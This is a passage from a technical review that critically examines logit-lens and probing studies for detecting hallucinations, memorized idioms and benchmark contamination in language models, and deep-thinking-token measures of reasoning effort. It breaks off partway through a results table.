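In *TriLens*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) apply the logit lens at every layer to the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. They keep only the entropy of each reading, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are, and train a small neural network on these numbers. Across three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four question-answering benchmarks, TriLens had AUROCs from 0.81 to 0.94, compared with 0.53 to 0.75 for perplexity, a simple measure of how improbable the model finds the answer. When they trained TriLens on one benchmark and tested it on another, it averaged 0.85, compared with 0.68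 for a classifier that reads hidden states.

This apparent clear win over the output's confidence comes from an uneven comparison, because TriLens is trained on thousands of labelled examples, while perplexity and the other output-based scores use none. A fair comparison would train the same network on the final layer's probabilities alone. That version might do well on TriviaQA, where the model has to answer from memory, because the most informative single layer there was near the end of the network. By contrast, *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection* (Xinpeng Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the signal as stronger in intermediate layers than in the final one.

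One of Yang and colleagues' comparisons comes close to testing settling depth. They trained the same network on the divergence between each layer's reading and the final one, the quantity the divergence rules use. This version did worse than TriLens on all four benchmarks, with AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.89, and adding the divergence to TriLens changed the average by less than 0.001. It was weakest on HaluEval, where the middle layers had already converged on the final prediction whether the answer was right or hallucinated. So the sharpness of each layer's reading was more informative than how early the reading agreed with the final one.

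Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HalluTracer*, trained a separate probe on each layer at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and averaged the probes' scores. Across six models and four benchmarks, this method had the highest AUROC in 23 of 24 cases. They compared it with other trained detectors, most of which also use internal states, but not with plain output confidence. They trained and tested on different parts of the same benchmark.

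Learning how much weight to give each layer improved the AUROC by at most 0.72 points on a scale of 100. So although reading many layers helped, it hardly mattered which layer a given score came from. This weakens the case for settling depth, but not decisively, because a settling depth isn't a weighted sum of layer scores.

Lee and Yoshinaga (2026), in *Lightweight Hallucination Detection via Semantic Token-Group Logit Trajectories*, asked models whether 6,084 statements were true or false. They recorded the logits of "True", "Yes", "Correct" and their opposites at each layer and trained a classifier on them. Their test of transfer was strict, since they left one of six topics out of the training data each time and tested on it. They also report how often the model's own answer was right:

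| Model | Model's own answer | Probe on one layer's hidden state | Logits across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50.8% | 75.0% | 73.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.9% | 86.7% | 86.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90.0% | 90.5% | 90.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 82.9% | 88.5% | 86.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 89.1% | 90.8% | 89.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 89.7% | 91.3% | 90.8% |

The trajectory beats the model's own answer in all six models, but by less than a point in the two largest, and a probe on a single layer beats the trajectory in five of the six. Even in the smallest model, where the gain is large, choosing a better cut-off for the final logits might recover much of it, but Lee and Yoshinaga didn't test this. A model that answers "True" to almost everything scores about 50% on balanced data, even if its final logits separate true statements from false ones well.

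They did find a general bias towards "True". "True" tended to rise in earlier layers than "False", whether or not the statement was true. A "False" answer could therefore settle later simply because it has to overcome this bias.

None of these studies shows that a classifier trained on the whole trajectory beats one trained on the final output alone. This would be easy to check by training one classifier on the last layer's probabilities and another on the whole trajectory, then comparing them on a new topic among answers of equal confidence.

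### Wrong answers and guesses

Even a detector that passed this test would have learned to separate right answers from wrong ones, rather than recalled answers from guessed ones. If a model correctly guesses that Lindgren was born in Sweden, every detector above would classify the answer as good.

A model may also give a wrong answer without guessing. Huang and colleagues give the example of a model confidently stating that Ian Fleming wrote *The Spy Who Came in from the Cold*. The model may have stored a strong link between Fleming and spy novels, which would make this error closer to a heuristic than to a random pick. TruthfulQA covers falsehoods that many people believe, which a model could have memorized word for word.

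Jiang and colleagues sorted about 200 of the wrong answers in their study by hand: 109 named a wrong entity, 57 were irrelevant and 38 expressed uncertainty. The reply about Barrow is one of the uncertain ones and is hardly a guess. Some of the correct answers may be guesses, however, because Jiang and colleagues assume that a model has memorized a fact if it answers correctly for any one wording, while PRISM counts an answer that appears for only one wording as guesswork.

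In other cases, the model didn't produce the answer. Lee and Yoshinaga's labels, and those on three of Guo and colleagues' four benchmarks, mark whether a given statement is true. The benchmark also supplied at least some of the answers that TriLens scores. Yang and colleagues suggest that the readings become uncertain when the model recalls the true answer while its input contains a false one. If so, the detector is detecting a conflict between the model's stored knowledge and its input, and no guess is involved.

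Saynova and colleagues trained a small classifier on PRISM, the only one here whose labels describe the process itself. It sorted items into the four scenarios with an accuracy of 72% for GPT-2 XL, 78% for Llama 2 7B and 74% for Llama 2 13B, where chance is 25%. Its inputs were causal tracing results, which take many runs with added noise per prompt, rather than lens readings from a single run. It may also have learned to recognize confident predictions or well-known subjects, since PRISM's groups differ in both.

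## Memorized text and leaked test questions

To show that a model had recalled a fact, PRISM first had to rule out heuristics that could have produced the same answer. Idioms require less of this checking, because it is very hard to guess "milk" from "crying over spilt" without having read the phrase before. If recalling an idiom leaves a recognizable pattern in the layers, researchers could look for that pattern when a model answers exam questions, where a correct answer may be a memorized solution.

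### Idioms

In *Understanding Transformer Memorization Recall Through Idioms*, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2022) used 814 English idioms. They left out idioms shorter than four words and those whose ending could be guessed from another word, such as "it's raining cats and dogs", where "cats" gives away "dogs". They counted an idiom as memorized by a model if the model completed it correctly. GPT-2 Medium had memorized 364 by this measure.

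They used the logit lens to track the rank and probability, at every layer, of the word the model would finally predict. Memorized endings went through two phases. In the first, candidate promotion, the word climbed from thousands of places down the ranking almost to the top, while its probability stayed near zero. In the second, confidence boosting, its probability rose steeply and passed 0.6 by the last layer. The phases were much less distinct for idioms the model got wrong and for snippets of Wikipedia, and the final probability was around 0.2.

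The paper infers that models store and retrieve memorized text in their early layers. But in its curves, the memorized ending's rank stops climbing nearer the middle, at layer 20 of 36 in GPT-2 Large, and at layer 16 of 24 when GPT-2 Medium completed facts instead of idioms. Memorized endings also started at a lower rank, averaging about 6,000 in GPT-2 Medium, compared with 3,000 for other predictions.

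Haviv and colleagues also switched off MLP neurons in GPT-2 Medium, in up to three neighbouring layers at a time, and checked whether the model still completed 100 memorized idioms. Recall suffered most when they switched off neurons in the first layer, and the effect fell steeply over the first ten layers. In the upper layers, switching off neurons rarely changed the completion. This shows that recall needs the early layers, but other predictions may need them just as much. The experiment didn't test this, because it included only idioms that the model had memorized.

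The most useful result for judging settling depth is in the paper's appendix. Haviv and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to tell memorized idioms from the others and varied the information it received. The table gives its accuracy, where chance is 50%. The two BERT models fill in a missing word instead of continuing a text:

| Information given to the classifier | GPT-2 Medium | GPT-2 Large | BERT Base | BERT Large |
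|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the predicted word at every layer | 84.6% | 84.0% | 84.2% | 77.6% |
| Its probability at the last layer only | 79.5% | 83.3% | 77.7% | 74.2% |
| Its rank at every layer | 63.2% | 59.5% | 73.3% | 64.5% |

The ranks, which determine the settling depth, were the least informative of the three inputs, although a linear classifier may not make full use of them. The final probability did almost as well as the whole profile, trailing it by 0.7 to 6.5 points. This comparison was missing for the error detectors in the previous section. It suggests that memorized idioms can be distinguished mainly because the model is confident about them.

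The labels may explain part of this. The idioms labeled as memorized are the ones the model got right, so the classifier could also be separating right answers from wrong ones. A model may also understand an idiom that it fails to complete. *Memorization or Reasoning?* (2025), a study of idioms in six languages, found that models understood memorized idioms better, but in Chinese some models were also accurate on idioms they hadn't memorized.

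### LogitTrace

Exam questions may be contaminated, meaning that the model saw them or their answers in training. A common check is to show the model the first part of a question and see whether it can write the rest. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) ran this check on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. When shown the first 60% of each question, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, accurately reproduced the remaining text for more than half of them. When shown 80% of the question, it gave the correct answer 63.8% of the time.

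Such a check relies on the original wording, but having seen a question may still help a model answer a reworded version. He, Zhao and colleagues (2025, *LogitTrace*) tried to detect contamination from the model's layers instead. They expected a model to commit early to a memorized answer and to build up a reasoned one gradually.

They give the model a problem followed by "Answer:", which leaves it no room to reason in writing. At the position where the answer should begin, they apply the logit lens after every layer and ignore everything except digits:

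p(d) = probability of digit d / total probability of the ten digits

From these ten numbers they compute the highest one and the entropy:

H = − sum over digits d of p(d) · log p(d)

The entropy is about 2.30 when all digits are equally likely and 0 when only one is possible. If one digit has a probability of 0.9 and the others share the rest equally, it is about 0.54, so entropy should drop early in a model that commits early.

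LogitTrace tracks the ten digit probabilities, the highest probability and the entropy across the layers, which gives 12 curves. Including each curve's change from one layer to the next brings the total to 24. A small convolutional network detects short patterns along these curves and labels the item contaminated or clean.

For training and testing, He and colleagues took contaminated items from MATH-500 and from the 1983 to 2024 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, keeping only those whose text the model could complete exactly. The clean items came from AIME 2025, Minerva Math and LiveMathBench. They also had GPT-4o-mini rephrase every problem, make small edits to it and translate it into French, leaving numbers and formulas unchanged.

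The table gives the AUROC on three versions of the problems, followed by the share of contaminated items that the detector flagged at its chosen threshold:

| Model | AUROC: original | Rephrased | French | Flagged: original | Rephrased | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.982 | 0.944 | 0.837 | 95.6% | 63.1% | 20.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-7B | 0.962 | 0.918 | 0.900 | 89.4% | 56.2% | 64.2% |
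| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.958 | 0.927 | 0.865 | 95.7% | 63.0% | 46.4% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 0.905 | 0.960 | 0.927 | 87.5% | 93.1% | 78.1% |

Despite the 20.0% detection rate, the AUROC shows that the detector still ranked most contaminated items above most clean ones. Translation seems to have lowered the scores of both groups, since false alarms on clean items also fell, from 5.6% to 1.5%. A threshold chosen for French might have caught many more contaminated items. A few of the paper's numbers conflict. For example, it gives the detection rate for lightly edited problems on Qwen-3-8B as 64.4% in one place and 90.0% in another.

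LogitTrace did much better on reworded problems than tests based on completion did. Asking Qwen-2.5-7B to complete the text caught 16.7% of the rephrased contaminated items, and flagging items with unusually low perplexity caught 29.2%.

He and colleagues also ran a controlled test on Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the detector once, kept it fixed, and then fine-tuned the model on a set of target problems with LoRA, a method that adds a limited number of trainable weights. The more weights they added, the more problems the model could reproduce and the more the detector flagged:

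| Weights added | Problems completed exactly | Problems flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 2.2% |
| 20 million | 27.2% | 14.9% |
| 80 million | 52.2% | 29.7% |
| 340 million | 69.8% | 39.9% |
| 1.3 billion | 78.5% | 45.1% |

### What else the detector could be detecting

The contaminated and clean items come from different tests, so they differ in difficulty, subject and answer format as well as in whether the model was trained on them. AIME answers, for example, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, while answers in other sets can take other forms. A detector that had only learned to recognize the kind of problem would do well on the original items, and also on the rephrased ones, because rephrasing changes neither the difficulty nor the answer.

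The fine-tuning test avoids this problem because it compares the same items before and after training. It is good evidence that training on a problem can change the readings in the direction that the detector flags. But the test has no control group of similar problems left out of the fine-tuning. Many rounds of training on mathematics problems may change the readings for all such problems, in which case the detector would also have flagged more problems that the model had never seen.

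The test also shows that the detector doesn't track exact reconstruction, the criterion for its contaminated label. Before fine-tuning, Llama could complete 17.8% of the target problems exactly, but the detector flagged only 2.2% of the target problems. In the main experiment, it flagged 95.7% of the items that Llama could complete. After the heaviest fine-tuning, the detector failed to flag at least a third of all the problems even though the model could reproduce them word for word.

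Using exact completion as the label also guarantees that the completion baseline detects 100% of the contaminated items, so that score isn't informative. The same baseline flagged between 8.7% and 14.4% of the clean items, depending on the model, and by the paper's own criterion those items look contaminated too.

The evidence for early commitment is weaker than the evidence that the two groups differ. He et al. present heatmaps of the average curves that show stronger activity in the early and middle layers for contaminated items, but they didn't measure the depth at which a decision settles. They also trained detectors on only part of the network and scored them with F1, which combines the share of contaminated items caught with the share of flags that are correct. For Qwen-2.5-7B, F1 was 68.7% with the first third of the layers, 81.4% with the first half and 95.2% with all of them.

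F1 depends on the mix of items, so the first of these scores may be less impressive than it sounds. The rates reported for this model are consistent with a test set of 113 contaminated and 54 clean items, on which a detector that flagged everything would have an F1 of about 81%. The scores therefore show that much of the signal comes after the first third of the network, but not that the first third holds a useful signal.

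LogitTrace rescales every curve so that its average over the layers is zero. This largely hides how confident the model is at the end, so the detector can't simply pick out the confident answers. But the rescaling may also explain another of the paper's results, which seems to show that the order of the layers matters. A network that averaged each curve over the layers did no better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.504. If this network received the rescaled curves, as the paper describes, its input was zero for every item, so it could not have done better.

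The curves also may not follow the answer at all. The detector doesn't check whether the highest-scoring digit is correct. In Llama 3.1, any whole number up to 999 is a single token, so the ten digit tokens don't include an answer like 204. LogitTrace works about as well on Llama as on the other models, which suggests that its signal isn't the memorized answer becoming the highest-scoring token.

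He and colleagues applied the detector for Qwen-2.5-Math-7B to the mathematics questions in MMLU, where earlier work had reported contamination. The detector flagged 94.9% of them, and the model's accuracy on those was 33 points higher than on the rest. They take this as a sign that the detector finds familiar questions, but it could equally be finding easy ones.

Researchers could resolve much of this by splitting the AIME 2025 problems at random, fine-tuning a model on one half and testing whether the detector flags that half more often than the other. The halves would have the same answer format and, on average, the same difficulty, so only exposure could explain a difference. AIME 2025 has just 30 problems, so the experiment would need a larger set or many random splits.

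Researchers can also look up what a model has seen if its training data is public. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, used OLMo 2, whose training text is open and searchable. For each token in a written solution, they took the model's 20 most likely candidates and checked how closely the candidates' probabilities matched how often they appeared in similar contexts in the training text. In one example, the model miscounted a list of fruit and wrote "appearing 5 times". The phrase "appearing 5" is common in the training text, so the model may have continued a familiar phrase instead of counting. Their score measures how strongly common phrases influence the model. It doesn't show whether a particular exam question leaked, but searching the training text could help determine that.

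### Layers 18 to 20 in Qwen2.5-Math

*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, ICML, 2026) places the retrieval of memorized answers well past the middle of the network. Yan and colleagues studied Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which has 28 layers, after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the model's final answer and rewards the model if it is right. Shao and colleagues had reported in 2025 that Qwen2.5-Math improved on standard benchmarks even when the rewards were random or went to wrong answers. Yan and colleagues suspect that such training brings out answers the model had already memorized.

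They call a question leaked if the model got it wrong before this training and right afterwards, and stable if it got it right both times. This definition is indirect, since a model can improve on a question for other reasons. LiveMathBench, which they treat as free of leaks, also contains questions that went from wrong to right. They attribute these improvements to better formatting and to abilities the model already had.

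Results from two control models support the view that something unusual happens in Qwen. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B couldn't complete truncated MATH-500 questions and gained little from the spurious rewards. The training made the correct answers to MATH-500 questions more probable in Qwen and less probable in the controls, while the text as a whole became less probable in both.

To find which layers produced the accuracy gain, Yan and colleagues copied internal states from the trained model into the original model one layer at a time and measured how much of the gain each copy recovered. Copying MLP outputs recovered more than copying attention outputs. Recovery was high from the early layers through layer 20, then dropped sharply at layer 21. They single out layers 18 to 20 as the point where the model retrieves the memorized answer.

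But patches in much earlier layers worked about as well, so layers 18 to 20 stand out on the curve only as the last ones before the drop. Yan and colleagues attribute the drop to a change of format, in which the trained model's later layers produce states that the original model can't use.

The controls are also less informative than they look. Patching restored little accuracy in Llama and OLMo, but these models had gained little from spurious rewards, so there was little to restore. Qwen3-8B is more informative because it completed truncated questions and gained from spurious rewards, but its patching curve resembled those of Llama and OLMo. Yan and colleagues attribute the resemblance to weaker contamination.

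Their reset experiment is more direct. They took the trained model and returned the MLP weights of selected layers to their original values, or kept the trained weights only in those layers. The table gives the accuracy on leaked questions:

| Model | MATH-500 | Minerva Math |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 78% | 50% |
| Trained model | 98% | 88% |
| Trained, with layers 18–20 reset | 86% | 72% |
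| Trained, with layers 21–22 reset | 92% | 78% |
| Original, with trained weights in layers 21–22 only | 80% | 32% |

Resetting layers 18 to 20 did more harm than resetting layers 21 and 22, but it also reset three layers instead of two. Per layer, the losses are 4 and 3 points on MATH-500 and about 5 points each on Minerva Math. The reported percentages are all even numbers, which would fit samples of 50 questions. If the samples were that size, the two resets differ by three questions per benchmark. Showing that layers 18 to 20 are special would require resetting three layers elsewhere.

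In the first row of the table, the original model answers 78% of the leaked questions correctly, even though leaked questions are by definition ones it gets wrong. Perhaps the two measurements allowed different numbers of attempts, or many questions counted as leaked because the model happened to get them wrong the first time. Either way, the group probably includes many questions that the model could often solve without spurious training.

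The row for layers 21 and 22 on Minerva Math shows that the model did worse than the original when only those two layers had trained weights. With trained weights in layers 18 to 22, it scored 46%, also below the original's 50%. These results point to another limit of such experiments, since the layers contribute to the gain only as part of a network that training changed throughout.

### One problem seen through the logit lens

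Yan and colleagues illustrate retrieval with a MATH-500 problem that gives the inequality −4 < 2(x−1) < 8, whose solution has the form a < x < b, and asks for a + b. They sampled two solutions from the trained model, one ending in the correct answer, 4, and the other in 3. In the correct run, the MLP at layer 19 gave a weak signal, and the MLP at layer 23 then strongly promoted "4", which stayed ahead through the last layer. In the other run, the signal at layer 19 was weaker. The MLPs at layers 23 to 25 still promoted "4", but the model answered "3". They conclude that the memorized answer was available in both runs and that the strength of the earlier signal decided whether the model used it.

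The solutions suggest a simpler explanation. In the correct run, the model worked out that −1 < x < 5 and added −1 and 5 before giving its final answer. In the other run, it wrote code that added 1 to the lower bound but mistakenly left the upper one unchanged, giving −1 and 4, which add up to 3. If the lens reading comes from the final answer, both answers follow from what the model had already written, without any need for retrieval. The "4" in the failed run could also come from the text, since the mistaken upper bound was 4.

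In Llama and OLMo, the final answer became readable only in the last few layers, whether it was right or wrong. An answer that takes over at layer 23 of 28 does so earlier than that, but still late in the network. This comparison is also between different models and based on very few problems.

A later experiment in the same paper avoids some of these weaknesses. Yan and colleagues trained a probe at layer 19 to recognize leaked questions, and weakened 50 neurons there only when the probe's score was high. The probe fired on 79 of the 128 leaked MATH-500 questions and on none of the 130 questions from AIME 2025 and LiveMathBench. With the neurons weakened, the model no longer answered 19 of the 128 questions correctly. Those 19 answers depended on the neurons in some way, although here too the probe may have learned to recognize the benchmark. The model kept its correct answer on most of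 the questions where the probe fired.

The labels are uncertain, as Minerva Math shows. For the same model, Yan and colleagues treat it as contaminated, while He and colleagues use it as clean because, they say, it appeared after the models they tested. But Minerva Math dates from 2022, before any of those models. If Qwen was trained on it, LogitTrace was trained partly on mislabelled items, and its high AUROC would more likely reflect differences between the benchmarks.

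### A direction for reasoning and recall

Instead of following an answer through the layers, Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked at the hidden state at the end of the question, just before the model begins to answer. They compared questions that call for reasoning with questions that call for recall, and took the difference between the two averages at each layer:

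r = average hidden state (reasoning questions) − average hidden state (recall questions)

A hidden state that points along r resembles those of typical reasoning questions. The researchers sorted the questions partly by benchmark, counting school mathematics as reasoning and trivia as recall. For MMLU-Pro, which mixes subjects, they had GPT-4o rate how much reasoning each question needs. In four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the two groups separated well, especially in the middle layers. In Llama 3 8B, a hidden state's position along r had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4o's ratings.

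This shows that the models represent the type of question they are given, but it doesn't show how they answer it. A leaked mathematics problem is still a reasoning question, and a contamination test is meant to detect whether the model has answered such a question from memory.

Hong and colleagues also changed the hidden states. Pushing them along r for reasoning questions and against it for recall questions raised accuracy in most cases, for instance from 49.0% to 53.1% for Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They chose the size of the push using separate validation questions. On 184 questions whose hidden states lay on the wrong side, the push raised accuracy from 0 to 21%. This result is weaker than it sounds because they had selected questions that the model got wrong, so accuracy could not fall, and guessing among MMLU-Pro's ten options would give about 10%.

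Only one experiment bears on contamination. GSM-Symbolic takes problems from GSM8K and changes their numbers and other details. When Hong and colleagues pushed the hidden states away from reasoning, all four models lost more accuracy on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K. A small push slightly raised accuracy on GSM8K. We would expect this if the models answer some GSM8K problems from memory. But the evidence is about the benchmark as a whole, so we can't use it to tell which answers came from memory.

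### Changing the question

Altering a question can show more about how a model reached a single answer. He and colleagues describe a model that was asked how far a regular pentagon must turn before it looks the same. It answered 72 degrees, and gave the same answer when the prompt contained only the keywords "minimum rotation degrees, regular pentagon, symmetry". It also gave 60 degrees for a hexagon and 80 for a meaningless "4.5-sided polygon", so it was dividing 360 by the number it was given. He and colleagues see the answer to the keywords as recall, but a stored answer about pentagons wouldn't let the model do that division for other shapes.

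In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied this idea systematically. They tested three reasoning models, versions of Qwen2.5 trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, on 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages. The models could answer some of these problems without writing any reasoning. They may have computed the answers in their hidden states, which the paper calls latent reasoning, or they may have remembered them.

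To find out, the researchers took the problems that a model solved without written reasoning in at least one of ten attempts. They changed one number in each so that the old answer should no longer be right. A model that repeats the old answer has probably memorized it. They also reworded each problem without changing its meaning. The table shows the results with no written reasoning, and in brackets with it:

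| Model | Old answer after a number change, English | Old answer, Swahili | Right answer after rewording, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31% (25%) | 52% (19%) | 70% (100%) |
| 14B | 27% (16%) | 47% (22%) | 86% (100%) |
| 32B | 32% (20%) | 37% (22%) | 81% (99%) |

Without written reasoning, the models still gave the old answer to around 30% of the changed English problems, but this overstates memorization. About a tenth of the changes didn't alter the correct answer, and with ten attempts per problem, a model may also reach the old answer by chance. Even with written reasoning, which should let the models take the new number into account, they gave the old answer to 16 to 25% of the English problems. The difference between the two conditions, 6 to 12 percentage points, is a rougher but probably fairer estimate of memorization.

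The results on reworded problems, which Liu and colleagues take as further evidence against memorization, are less convincing. LogitTrace exists because contamination can survive rewording, so a model that solves a reworded problem may still have memorized the solution. The lower accuracy without written reasoning also doesn't show that the model relied on the original wording. The researchers had picked problems that the model solved at least once in ten tries, and it would fail to solve some of those in another ten tries even if the wording stayed the same.

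Changing the numbers is the better test, although a model can fail it without having memorized anything. In the study of OLMo 2, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 82.0% to 25.6% after Li and colleagues lengthened the numbers, turned whole numbers into decimals or moved the problem into base 2. These changes make a problem harder as well as less familiar. A model that has memorized the problem should give the old answer, while one that makes a mistake working through the new version will give a new wrong answer. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these errors, so Liu and colleagues' count of old answers matters.

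They also used the logit lens to follow the rank of the correct answer through the layers. The curves had a similar shape in all 11 languages, which suggests that the models form answers in much the same way in each. But they didn't plot separate curves for problems where the model repeated the old answer and problems where it adapted.

That split would provide the comparison within one benchmark that LogitTrace lacks. Researchers would use the changed version of each problem only to sort the original problems into probably memorized and probably computed. They would then measure the settling depth on the original wording, which the model answers correctly in both groups. Measuring it on the changed version would bring back the difficulty with mislabelled images, whose false labels settled late, perhaps because the network had to override the image's content. The two groups would also need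 equal final confidence, since confidence explained most of the difference between memorized idioms and the rest.

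## Deep-thinking tokens as a measure of reasoning effort

LogitTrace reads the layers at one position, where the answer begins. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, and each of those tokens has its own settling depth. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026), Chen, Peng and colleagues at the University of Virginia and Google counted how many of these tokens settle late. They assume that a token took more thinking if its prediction kept changing into the last layers, so a response with a larger share of late-settling tokens would reflect more effort, whatever its length. They report that this share predicts correct answers better than length or confidence does.

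### How the ratio works

For every token the model generates, Chen and colleagues apply the logit lens after each layer. They compare the resulting distribution Q with the final layer's distribution P, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

D = H((P + Q)/2) − ½ · H(P) − ½ · H(Q)

H is the entropy. The token settles at the first layer where D is 0.5 or less. If this layer is in roughly the last 15% of the network, the token counts as a deep-thinking token. The exact cut-off is 0.85 times the number of layers, rounded up, so in GPT-OSS-120B, which has 36 layers, deep-thinking tokens are those that settle in layers 31 to 36. The deep-thinking ratio of a response is

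DTR = number of deep-thinking tokens / number of all generated tokens

Suppose a ten-layer model writes "The answer is 13." as five tokens. Only layers 9 and 10 count as deep. In this invented example, every divergence is above 0.5 up to layer 5:

| Token | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0 | 7 |
| answer | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0 | 8 |
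| is | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0 | 6 |
| 13 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0 | 10 |
| . | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 0 | 6 |

Only "13" settles in the deep layers, so the ratio is 1/5, or 20%.

Like any first-appearance rule, this one can count a token as settled too early because of a chance dip in divergence. The full stop counts as settled at layer 6, although its divergence then climbs back to 0.72. Using the running minimum, the lowest divergence so far, doesn't change where a token settles, because the minimum first reaches 0.5 at the same layer as the divergence itself. Chen and colleagues nevertheless give it as the reason their rule is strict. If we required the divergence to stay below 0.5, the full stop would settle at layer 9 and the ratio would double to 40%.

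A threshold of 0.5 is also quite lenient. If the final layer is certain that the next token is "13", an earlier layer counts as settled once the lens gives "13" a probability of about 29%, even if it ranks another token higher. (This assumes that the divergence is in bits. The paper doesn't name the unit, but it also tries a threshold of 0.75, which no divergence could exceed if it used natural logarithms.)

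It is unclear whether the experiments used the standard logit lens. The printed formula, softmax(U · h), and the algorithm listing both omit the normalization step that these models apply before the unembedding. The appendices don't mention the step, and the paper has no link to code. Authors often leave normalization out of their notation, so the experiments may still have included it. If they didn't, the length of the hidden state vector would have affected how sharp each layer's distribution looked, and therefore the layer at which each token settled.

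The correlation between the ratio and accuracy depends heavily on the choice of divergence. For GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.869 on one mathematics competition and 0.895 on another. With the KL divergence, the correlations were −0.698 and 0.409, and with the cosine similarity between hidden states, 0.633 and 0.172. Chen and colleagues attribute the KL result to numerical instability, but they kept the threshold at 0.5, so the divergences weren't compared on equal terms. Under KL, the lens has to give "13" a probability of about 71% before the token counts as settled.

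### Correlation with accuracy

Chen and colleagues tested eight variants of four models. Six were GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, each set to low, medium and high reasoning in the system prompt. The others were Qwen3-30B-Thinking and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from the mathematics competitions AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Each variant answered every question 25 times.

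For each of the 32 combinations of variant and benchmark, they sorted the responses by their ratio, divided them into five bins of equal size, and correlated the ratio with accuracy across the five bins. They did the same for length and for several measures of confidence. One of these, self-certainty, is the average distance between the model's output distribution and a uniform one:

| Measure | Mean correlation with accuracy | Negative correlations out of 32 |
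|---|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.687 | 2 |
| Self-certainty | 0.605 | 3 |
| Shorter length | 0.594 | 3 |
| Lower entropy | 0.571 | 4 |
| Higher log probability | 0.527 | 5 |
| Lower perplexity | 0.219 | 10 |

The ratio has a higher mean correlation than self-certainty and beat it in 20 of the 32 combinations, but nearly all of the difference in the means comes from two of them: the Llama model on GPQA-Diamond, where self-certainty had a correlation of −0.532, and GPT-OSS-20B at low reasoning on HMMT, where it had −0.489. Without these two, the means are 0.681 for the ratio and 0.680 for self-certainty. Leaving out self-certainty's worst results favours it, and failing less often is an advantage of the ratio. But the ratio also failed badly once, with a correlation of −0.657 for Qwen3 on AIME 2024.

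Longer responses were more accurate in only three combinations, all with GPT-OSS-120B at low reasoning. In the other 29, shorter length had a mean correlation with accuracy of 0.73, compared with 0.68 for the ratio. So for most of these models, counting tokens would have predicted accuracy at least as well.

### Five bins

With only five points, a correlation has to exceed 0.878 to be significant at the 5% level. The ratio's correlation exceeds that in 12 of the 32 combinations. It is positive in 30 of the 32, which is much stronger evidence than any single correlation. The combinations aren't independent, though, because six of the eight variants share two sets of weights and all eight answered the same questions.

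Correlations over bins also look stronger than the relationship they summarize. Suppose accuracy in the five bins is 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62%. The correlation between accuracy and bin number is 1, but across individual responses it would be only about 0.03, so knowing a response's bin would barely help us predict whether it is right. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports correlations of 0.20 to 0.37 in five reasoning models between accuracy and a different score, based on the confidence of each token. These seem to be correlations over individual responses, so they could reflect a stronger relationship than many of the 0.8s and 0.9s in Chen and colleagues' results.

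The paper's own baselines show how unreliable a correlation over five points can be. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log probability, so the two measures contain the same information, and sorting by either one puts the same responses in the same bins. Yet their mean correlations are 0.219 and 0.527, and for GPT-OSS-20B at medium reasoning on AIME 2025 they have opposite signs, −0.677 and 0.616. Perhaps a few responses with extreme perplexity pulled one bin far from the others.

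A more serious problem is that the bins seem to mix easy and hard questions. The paper describes pooling all the responses to a benchmark before sorting them into bins. If easy questions tend to produce high ratios, the top bin will contain mostly easy questions and its responses will be more accurate, even if the ratio can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one to the same question.

Difficulty does affect the correlation between response length and accuracy. *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) found that token count correlated negatively with accuracy on puzzles, and attributes this mainly to harder puzzles leading to longer responses. GPT-5 solved 83.8% of the easiest puzzles and 5.7% of the hardest. Difficulty also affects the confidence baselines in Chen and colleagues' comparison, so it doesn't explain why the ratio outperformed them. But it does mean that 0.687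 can't be read as a measure of how well the ratio identifies good reasoning. Comparing the 25 responses to each question with one another would test that directly, but Chen and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

### Think@n

The second experiment avoids this problem because it compares responses to the same question. A common way to improve accuracy is to sample many responses and take a majority vote on the answer. Chen and colleagues' method, Think@n, starts 48 responses, computes the ratio on the first 50 tokens of each, stops the half with the lowest ratios, completes the remaining 24, and takes a majority vote on their answers.

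They compared it with a vote among all 48 and with a version that keeps the half with the highest self-certainty, also over the first 50 tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over ten trials:

| Model | Method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2024 | HMMT 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, medium | Single response | 80.0 | 81.6 | 62.6 | 69.9 |
| | Vote among all 48 | 92.7 | 92.7 | 80.0 | 73.8 |
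| | Half chosen by self-certainty | 87.3 | 91.3 | 78.0 | 76.0 |
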